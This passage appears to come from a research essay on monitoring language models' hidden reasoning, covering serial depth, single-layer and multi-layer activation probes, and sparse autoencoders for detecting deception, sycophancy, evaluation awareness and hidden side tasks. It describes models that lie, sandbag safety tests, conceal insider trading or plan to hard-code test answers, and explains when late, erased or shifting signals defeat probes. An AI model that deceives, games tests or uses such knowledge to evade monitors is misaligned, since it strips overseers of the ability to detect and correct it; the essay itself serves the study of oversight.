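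For a standard transformer with L layers, a stream of width d and S tokens of text, they give a rule of thumb:

```
depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)      (logarithms rounded up)
```

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so the rule gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count by the same researchers gives 1,954. That is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same network, mainly because a gate can now compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing models counted in the same way.

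Under the rule of thumb, depth depends far more on the number of layers than on anything else. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of about 5,160. This rises to 5,220 if the text doubles, 5,400 if the width doubles, and 10,320 if the number of layers doubles.

Depth has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between parameters and data as they have before, depth would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By contrast, 1,000 steps of continuous reasoning would multiply a model's depth by 1,000 at once.

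### How much of the ceiling a model uses

An upper bound doesn't measure how much of the available depth a model uses for reasoning. Most of the 1,954 operations in Gemma 3 1B are levels of addition inside matrix multiplications. A typical layer accounts for 73 of the operations, and even a simple lookup may need at least one full layer.

In DeepSeek-V4, an extreme example, each of the 61 layers runs two repetitive normalizations of 100 operations each, adding 12,200 operations in total. The normalizations work on only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned weights, so they can't do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the model's high depth to a flaw in their definition. Excluding the normalizations shortens the longest path by 25%.

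The Claude experiments allow a rough guess at the number of steps. Unspoken concepts appear in Sonnet 4.5 from about 38% to 92% of its depth. About three steps fit in that band if each takes 17% of the network, as the two-hop swaps suggest, and six or seven fit if each takes 8%, like the step from 21 to 42 in Opus 4.5. Both step sizes are uncertain, because the first is a median over two-hop questions and the second comes from a single sum in a different model. Opus 4.5 reached its first result only at 71%, which would leave room for about three steps. Still, a network with a ceiling of thousands of operations can be limited to a handful of reasoning steps.

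A model can also run several chains in parallel, so it could compare many possible actions using only two or three steps for each. Serial depth limits how far the model can reason about any one action, but it gives little protection against harmful behaviour that takes a single step, such as giving a false answer to a question the model has already understood.

### Answers without written working

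Testing models without written reasoning shows more directly what they can do within these limits. In Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, three open models answered the same questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning in text. Each benchmark contributed 800 questions. The table gives accuracy without and then with written reasoning:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
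|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.8% → 73.6% | 23.1% → 91.1% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 4.7% → 63.3% | 16.8% → 84.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 68.8% → 71.3% | 74.1% → 78.7% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2% → 85.5% | 90.5% → 90.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |

Written reasoning made little difference on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, but a large difference in maths. Accuracy also fell steadily as problems needed more sequential steps, except when the model wrote out its reasoning, which kept accuracy about the same. This is the pattern to expect if a forward pass has room for only a few steps.

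But the 32B model still solved 40% of the school maths problems directly. These problems take two to eight steps, so the model must have done several internally or found shortcuts. The test doesn't quite isolate a single pass, since the models could write up to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, which leaves room for a short intermediate result. The larger model's advantage also doesn't show what depth contributes, because that model is wider too and has more than four times as many parameters.

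The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rated maths problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing down any working. No model AISI had tested before had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

Added depth probably can't explain all of this jump. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since OpenAI's models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, they think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, but the rated time rose by a factor of nearly seven. The comparison is rough, because the minutes a student needs can't be converted into a number of layers, and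 a model that knows more may need fewer steps for the same problem.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, and so does lower perplexity in the base model, which means the base model predicts text better. Unwritten reasoning can therefore improve without adding layers.

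Sheffield and colleagues point out that such tests may also miss some of a model's abilities, because the model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once. Fine-tuning it to do so, they add, might teach it new abilities instead of revealing existing ones. Opaque serial depth avoids these problems because it depends only on the model's design, but this also means it doesn't change when a model learns to make better use of its layers.

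AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading only the text will miss more of it, and overseers will have to rely more on probes of the models' layers.

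## How well a probe at one layer detects unwanted reasoning

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the computation that a second language model would need to read the same conversation. The most studied kind of probe is linear and reads the residual stream at a single layer, so it seems the most likely to miss unwanted reasoning if a deeper network spreads its computation over more layers.

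### Training a linear probe

A linear probe scores the stream vector h as w · h + b, and logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

```
probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))
```

Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. A simpler method sets w, without any training, to the average vector of the "yes" examples minus the average vector of the "no" examples.

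The examples often come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 8B in one prompt that it was an honest assistant and in another that it was a deceptive one. In both prompts, the model's reply was the same true fact, cut off five words before the end. Because the probe was applied only to this shared text, it had to detect how the instruction changed the model's processing.

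A reply has many tokens, and a pooling rule combines their scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules. Here are five of them, applied to a reply whose four tokens score 0, 0, 4 and 0:

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 1.0 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | 0.0 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 4.0 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average over a window, here two tokens | 2.0 |
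| Softmax | Average weighted by exp(score / 5) | 1.7 |

The sixth rule, attention pooling, learns a second vector that sets each token's weight. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a model's actions could cause serious harm. This is probably because the evidence is scattered through the conversation. Bajwa and Poesio got the best results from the last token when detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. The replies in their data followed a template and differed mainly in the final word.

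To choose a layer, researchers typically train a probe at each one and compare the probes by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set once. This finds the best layer for the training examples, which may not be the best layer for the behaviour an overseer will encounter.

### Small shares that add up

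The argument that spreading weakens such probes has four steps:

1. A deep network spreads the computation behind an unwanted conclusion over many layers.
2. Each layer therefore supplies only a small share of the signal.
3. A probe at one layer reads only that layer's share.
4. The share is too small to stand out from everything else the layer writes.

The experiments on depth make the first two steps of the argument plausible, at least for gradual refinement. But the third step is wrong for a probe on the residual stream, because the residual stream holds the sum of what each layer has added so far.

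Suppose that, along the direction the probe reads, each layer moves harmful and harmless cases apart by 0.2. Everything else the layer writes along that direction is noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the other layers. After n layers the shifts add up to 0.2n, but the noise grows only to √n:

```
separation after n layers = 0.2 n / √n = 0.2 √n
AUROC = Φ( separation / √2 )
```

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two random cases, each with its own noise.

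| What the probe reads | Separation | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's own output | 0.2 | 0.56 | 2% |
| Stream after 25 layers | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Stream after 64 layers | 1.6 | 0.87 | 23% |

A probe on the residual stream after all 64 layers detects unwanted reasoning fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but a probe on one layer's output is nearly useless. The AUROC on the stream would be the same if a single layer had supplied the whole shift of 12.8, so spreading the signal across layers doesn't make it harder to detect after the last layer.

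Doubling the depth to 128 layers doesn't necessarily make the stream harder to classify either. If each layer adds half the shift and half the noise variance, a probe on the stream does as well as before at any relative depth. Only the probe on a single layer's output gets worse, with its AUROC falling to 0.54.

These figures assume that noise is independent across layers. If the noise in any two layers has a correlation of 0.1, the AUROC after 64 layers is only 0.66, and more layers could not raise it above about 0.67. Gahtan and colleagues found correlated layer outputs in nearly all the models they studied, so real gains from accumulation are probably smaller than in the table. The figures also assume that all layers write their shares along the same direction. If each layer uses a different direction, and the noise from every layer covers all of those directions, even the best linear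 probe on the stream stays at an AUROC of 0.56.

Results from real models don't show probes getting worse as networks grow. Bajwa and Poesio report that McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored an AUROC of 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 0.913 on a 27B model with 62 layers and 0.916 on a 70B model with 80 layers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors, including two single-layer probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all the detectors did better on more capable models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of depth, since larger models are also wider and better trained.

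### Late, erased and shifting signals

The stream helps a probe only with what lower layers have written and higher layers have not removed. In a 64-layer model with the same noise as before, the timing of the signal matters a great deal:

| How the signal enters the stream | AUROC at layer 32 | AUROC at layer 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer adds 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Only the top 32 layers add it, 0.4 each | 0.50 | 0.87 |
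| Only the bottom 32 layers add it, 0.4 each | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| As above, but the top 32 layers erase three quarters of it | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Every layer adds 0.2, but in half the harmful cases the shift is reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Serial composition can produce the second case, in which a probe at the midpoint fails no matter how good its training data is. In the third case, later layers add unrelated material along the same direction, so the AUROC falls in the upper half even though nothing has been erased. A late decline in a real probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has erased anything.

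In the last row, the signal is present at both depths but points in opposite directions in different cases, so no linear probe can use it. A milder version of this problem is more realistic. Suppose there are four kinds of deception, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, and a probe for any one kind would reach an AUROC of 0.98. A single probe that averages the four directions gets half as much separation on each kind as that kind's own probe. AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, and the share of deceptive cases caught at a 1% false positive rate falls from 75% to 20%.

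*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten deception datasets. A generic pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is an upper bound, since the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results.

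Probes trained directly on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten at the same layer. Some of that success may come from quirks of each dataset, but the result suggests that the generic probe failed mostly because it read the wrong direction, not because the layer lacked the signal.

A model can also encode the same distinction along many directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The count may overstate the number of separate representations, because dimensions of the residual stream are correlated and a new probe can recover part of the old signal. But redundancy helps a detector, because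 it can use any of the directions.

### Where detection peaks

Studies of safety-related probes have settled on quite different depths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, developed the method with instructed honest and deceptive pairs that Bajwa and Poesio later adapted. The Apollo figures here come from Bajwa and Poesio's account:

| What the probe detects | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Study |
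|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 80 | 27.5% | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
| Instructed deception | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 37.5% | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Arguments for wrong answers | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek models | Varies | About 67% | Boxo and colleagues |
| High-stakes conversations | Llama 3.3 70B | 31 of 80 | 38.8% | McKenzie and colleagues |
| High-stakes conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 32 | 62.5% | Bajwa and Poesio |
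| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59.4% | Bajwa and Poesio |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable at later layers. To recognize sycophancy, for example, a model has to combine what the user claimed, whether the claim is true and what the reply says. That is plausible, but the gap between deception and the other two is less certain than it looks in the table. The AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the researchers chose the earliest of the best layers. Layer 20, where high-stakes detection peaked at 0.949, would have worked almost as well for deception.

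The two high-stakes probes were trained on the same data, yet their chosen layers are 24 percentage points of depth apart. The larger model may represent the stakes earlier, as Bajwa and Poesio suggest. The studies also differed in the type of probe and the measure used to pick the layer. In McKenzie and colleagues' 80-layer model, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly, so neighbouring layers would have done nearly as well.

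Probes for the answer a network has to produce give a different curve. Alain and Bengio put probes after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the image's label. The error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, and rose only once, by one percentage point. Training pushes the classifier's final layer to make the label easy to read, but next-token prediction doesn't require a language model's final layer to do the same for "this conversation is high-stakes".

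The best depth varies even more for other targets. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), hallucination probes worked best at 9% depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia 6.9B, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Jagged curves

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, show how unreliable a best layer can be. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports an AUROC for every layer it probed in three small models. The scores vary widely within each model:

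| Model | Layers probed | Median AUROC | Highest | Lowest | Largest change between neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 32 | 0.58 | 0.70 (layer 31) | 0.40 (layer 7) | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 0.51 | 0.61 (layer 1) | 0.38 (layer 23) | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 | 0.45 | 0.75 (layer 13) | 0.38 (layer 9) | 0.31 |

In Gemma 3 4B, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.44 at layer 12 to 0.75 at layer 13, then falls back to 0.44 at layer 14. Residual streams at neighbouring layers are usually very similar, so this change more likely comes from the probe's fitted direction than from the model gaining and losing the information that quickly.

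Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score. With 50 positive and 50 negative test cases, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06. The best of 33 independent useless probes would score about 0.62 on average. Probes at neighbouring layers aren't independent, which reduces the inflation, but an overseer should still test the chosen layer on fresh data.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the best depth for detecting evaluation awareness moved from late to early as models grew. In Qwen 2.5, it was 96% of the way through the network for the 1.5B model, 97% for the 3B, 56% for the 7B, 2% for the 14B and 3% for the 32B. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found a peak at layer 2 in the 32B model.

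Manek's probes read the residual stream as it enters a layer and average it over the prompt's tokens. For the 14B model, the best layer was the first, where the stream holds only the token embeddings. The probe there could use only which tokens the prompt contained, not their order, so its performance is unlikely to reflect an understanding of the situation.

The results also conflict between studies. Manek places the peak for Gemma 2 9B at 98% depth, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) places it at layer 4 of 41 for both the base and chat versions. Both studies used questions from the same benchmark.

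*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports probe AUROCs of 0.829 at layer 24 and 0.816 at layer 23, but only 0.642 at layer 71. The probes were trained on different data, so the lower score at layer 71 may not mean that the signal fades in late layers. Prompt length alone, tested as a possible shortcut, gave an AUROC of 0.584, well below the layer 23 probe's 0.816.

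### Strategic deception and the false-alarm limit

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts and tested it on more realistic deception. Natarajan and colleagues report that it scored an AUROC above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

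The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%, so the probe missed nearly seven times as many deceptive replies as the original result implied. Training can also degrade probes. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, the probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

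Other probes' detection rates fall even more at strict thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at 1% false positives on neutral turns. If its scores had followed the normal distributions of the 64-layer example, it would have caught about 71%. A few harmless cases with very high scores can cause this kind of gap, because they force the threshold up while barely changing the AUROC.

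### Layer choice against other choices

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different layers, facts, token selections and pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then measured how much each choice contributed to the variation in AUROC:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
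| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the layer. But a choice explains more of the variation when researchers vary it more widely, and in Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which range from about the midpoint to about three quarters of the way up. The result suggests that an overseer doesn't need to choose the exact layer carefully within that range. It doesn't show that a probe at layer 3 would work, or that any of the three layers comes after every conclusion the overseer needs to catch.

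A probe's performance at a fixed layer can also vary enormously with the test data. At a 1% false positive rate, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high stakes caught 94% of cases on data like its training set but only 7% on real conversations. Their deception probes, all at layer 12, scored up to 0.992 on one new dataset and no more than 0.706 on another. In the first dataset, as in training, only the instructions distinguished honest replies from deceptive ones, while in the second the replies themselves differed. Examples from the setting where the probe will run help a great deal, and McKenzie and colleagues saw a clear improvement with as few as 32.

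How well a probe works can depend as much on which token it reads as on which layer. In Donnelly and colleagues' test of hidden evaluation awareness, probes worked best just before the model began to reason. Later in the reasoning, their scores fell to near chance on two of the four sets of prompts.

### Topics, falsehoods, intentions and steps of reasoning

A probe's name can imply more than its training data support. McKenzie and colleagues' probe detects a kind of situation, so it should fire when a user asks about a failing dam, whether or not the model's answer is honest. An overseer can use it to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the model is misbehaving.

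*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) addresses a different task, detecting knowing falsehoods, which it defines as statements the model believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading statements that are true. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript contains the evidence against it, as when a model reports that a test passed after a tool showed that it failed. Otherwise it is introspective, and the label depends on what that model believes. In one experiment, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe that combined several layers distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, although the text contained nothing to tell them apart.

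The probe in *AgentDecept* read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. It could detect signs of falsification in the text, but it had no access to Gemini's beliefs or intentions.

Probes trained on instructed pairs come closer to detecting intention, because the two replies in each pair are the same and only the instruction differs. But a probe may still track whether a reply fits the role the model is playing. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model played a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company. The generic probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly did not.

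The instruction to deceive also comes before the reply, so the model can process it through all its layers before writing anything. Later tokens can then access the result through attention. That may be why these probes work at 27.5% or 37.5% depth. Their success there doesn't show that a model that chose to lie on its own would make that decision at the same depth.

None of these probes targets a single step of reasoning, such as combining two harmless facts into a plan to cheat. In the earlier coding example, the plan to hard-code three answers forms around layer 38 of 60, so a probe at layer 30 can't detect it as it forms. That probe has direct evidence only after the model has written part of the plan into its code, when a monitor that reads only the text can detect it too.

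## Monitors that read several layers

If a plan to cheat forms at layer 38 of a 60-layer model, a monitor that reads layer 45 as well as layer 30 might detect it before the model writes any code. Layer 45 alone might be enough, because the residual stream accumulates what every layer adds. Reading both helps if the model has erased part of the signal by layer 45, or if the signal appears at different depths in different texts. One hint of this comes from Sonnet 4.5, where applying the Jacobian lens to a single layer revealed only part of what appeared across the middle band.

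### Three ways to combine layers

The simplest method trains a separate linear probe at each of k layers and averages their scores. With hᵢ for the stream at the i-th chosen layer:

```
average:         score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k       where sᵢ = wᵢ · hᵢ + bᵢ
```

The second method joins the streams end to end into one long vector and trains a single linear probe on it:

```
concatenation:   score = w · [h₁; h₂; …; h_k] + b
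                       = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w_k · h_k + b
```

Both scores are weighted sums over layers, but concatenation trains all the weights together, so the probe can learn to subtract one layer from another. With opposite weights on layers 30 and 45, for example, it reads only what layers 31 to 45 added.

The invented 64-layer model from the discussion of single-layer probes shows when this matters. Here are the AUROCs of the best possible probes for three of the earlier cases, with the same noise:

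| How the signal enters the stream | Layer 32 | Layer 64 | Average of both | Both concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer adds 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Only the top 32 layers add it, 0.4 each | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| The bottom 32 layers add 0.4 each, and the top 32 erase three quarters of it | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Under gradual refinement, layer 64 already holds the full sum, so adding layer 32 doesn't help. When the signal arrives late, the concatenated probe subtracts layer 32 to remove the noise that built up before the signal began. When later layers erase the signal, the probe gives layer 64 a negative weight, because a rise followed by a fall is more distinctive than the rise alone. In that case, averaging the two probes does slightly worse than using layer 32 alone, because the weak probe at layer 64 dilutes the strong one. These figures assume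 unlimited training data. A real concatenated probe over k layers has k times as many weights as a single-layer probe and can overfit.

The third method uses attention. McKenzie and colleagues' attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, and the same idea extends to layers. In its simplest form, with h(t, ℓ) for the stream at token t and layer ℓ:

```
weight(t, ℓ) = exp(q · h(t, ℓ)) / sum of exp(q · h) over all tokens and layers
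score        = sum over t and ℓ of  weight(t, ℓ) × (v · h(t, ℓ)) + b
```

The learned vector q sets the weights, and v scores what each position holds. Unlike the first two methods, this one can rely on layer 20 for one text and layer 50 for another.

### All the layers of Claude Sonnet 4

The main evidence that more layers help comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations in which the model gives harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores the text as the model writes it and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger it.

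The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat. They then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

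Fixing the refusal rate makes the comparison fair, because a probe can't do better by refusing more often. But each extra layer also gives the probe more weights, which could account for some of the improvement. The experiment used a single model, so it doesn't show whether monitors need to read more layers in deeper models. The probe also looked for harmful content that the model had written, and the results might differ for a hidden plan.

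*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports much less benefit from reading several layers. On the same model and data, a linear probe on all layers scored close to a linear probe on the single layer at 80% depth. A small nonlinear probe with 64 hidden neurons did worse with all layers than with one, perhaps because it had more inputs to overfit.

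The two results may be compatible because they use different measures. *Relative Representations* compares AUROCs, while the Anthropic result depends on one very strict threshold. If extra layers mainly lower the scores of a few harmless conversations that look dangerous, they could prevent many more attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate while barely changing the AUROC.

### The cost of more layers

A concatenated linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. For L layers and a stream of width d:

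```
operations per token ≈ 2 × L × d
```

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. The model actually has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the correct figure is about 667,000. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe.

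The probe's score is a sum over layers, so the system can add each layer's share to a running total as the layer finishes, without storing every layer's stream. The total is complete only after the highest layer the probe reads, so an overseer who stops the forward pass before then loses some of the benefit of reading several layers.

Training can be more demanding. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the activations of a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 take up about 16 kilobytes per token for one layer and 983 kilobytes for all layers. A million-token prompt therefore takes about 16 gigabytes for one layer and 983 gigabytes for all of them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that even with a single layer, training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Researchers can recompute the activations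 whenever they need them instead of storing them, but then they have to run the model's forward passes again.

### One layer and many tokens in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes that read a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. They did not compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation.

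The midpoint is a reasonable choice for this task because the request is already in the prompt and the model can recognize it without first working out a plan.

The researchers kept the layer fixed and varied how a probe combines tokens. They trained their probes on short prompts and tested some of them on attacks hidden in very long ones. An attention probe that weighed all the tokens together missed 88% of these attacks. A version that applied attention within windows of ten tokens and took the highest result missed only 3%, though false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, averaging over the whole text can obscure a short attack, however clearly the layer represents it.

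A comparison between probes that read different tokens therefore can't isolate the effect of reading different layers.

### Averaged and joint probes on FIBS

This problem affects the largest comparison of ways to combine layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They made most of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation and supplying a true or false reply. The models they probed had written few or none of the transcripts.

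They trained four kinds of probe on the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of each model's depth. Two kinds average the outputs of separate probes for each layer, which are linear in one case and small nonlinear networks in the other. The other two read the layers jointly:

- The covariance probe concatenates the six streams at each token and compresses them to a few dozen numbers. It scores the average of these numbers over the tokens and how they vary together.
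- The axial probe is a small transformer. In each of its four blocks, information moves first between tokens at the same layer and then between layers at the same token. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about 6 million comparisons per block, compared with 36 million if every position attended to every other.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn and used the difference between the probe's two scores. The monitor therefore scores a step only after the agent has taken it, which is too late if the step is irreversible.

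The joint probes did clearly better on Kimi K3:

| Probe | Tokens read | Trained weights | AUROC on SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear | Last token | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Averaged nonlinear | Last token | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Added question and answer | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | Added question and answer | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The gap was even wider on BashArena, a second set of agent tasks. There, the joint probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3, depending on the question, and the averaged probes scored 0.73 to 0.85.

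On the other larger models, all four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. At a 1% false-positive rate on Nemotron-3 Ultra (550 billion parameters), the averaged linear probes caught the most of the agent's misaligned steps. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe did best, catching 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3 did when it monitored the agent's text and actions.

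These results don't isolate the effect of reading more layers, because every probe read six layers. The joint probes also read more tokens and could learn relationships between them. Size alone doesn't explain their lead, since the averaged nonlinear probes had twice as many weights as the covariance probe. Tuning may explain part of it, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B. On Kimi K3, better settings would have raised the nonlinear probes' average AUROC on held-out FIBS data from 0.917 to 0.946.

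Unlike the other models, Kimi K3 also keeps its earlier reasoning in the text that the probes' activations come from. This probably isn't the cause, because the joint probes gained no advantage when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning in Nemotron-3 as well. Another possibility is Kimi K3's attention residuals, which let late layers retrieve earlier layers' outputs directly. If no single layer's vector contains all the relevant information, a probe that combines layers has more to gain. This is a guess, and testing it would require two models that differ only in how they connect their layers.

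The added question may explain why one token was enough on most models. It makes the model process new tokens, which can attend to the whole transcript and collect the relevant evidence in one place. A probe limited to the agent's original tokens might depend more on reading many positions or layers.

### Dictionaries that span layers

Unlike all these monitors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples of what to detect. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and closely approximates any given stream vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. An ordinary SAE covers one layer, but two kinds of dictionary track features across layers.

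In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual streams from every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature has the same direction at every layer, so researchers can see where it is active. Over 10 million tokens, most features appeared at several layers, but for any one token they were usually active at only one. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. The variance in the layer at which a feature was active was about 1% to 10% as large within a single token as over all tokens.

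This suggests that the best layer for detecting a concept changes from text to text, which would favour a monitor that reads several layers. But the method may exaggerate the effect. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature can drop out when others grow stronger, even though its signal is still in the stream. Representational drift would also make one concept look like different features at different depths. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with tuned lenses and found much the same pattern, although a tuned lens aligns layers for predicting the next token and may not align other information.

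A crosscoder allows for drift by giving each feature a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*:

```
features:         f = ReLU( E₁ h₁ + E₂ h₂ + … + E_L h_L + b )
reconstruction:   h at layer ℓ ≈ D_ℓ f + b_ℓ
```

The matrices E map all the layers to one list of feature strengths, and the matrices D reconstruct each layer from that list. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weakened above and below it, often gradually. Many remained substantial across most layers. The features' directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed considerably, even where the feature stayed strong. A probe trained at layer 30 of a deeper model could therefore fail at layer 40, although the concept is present at both.

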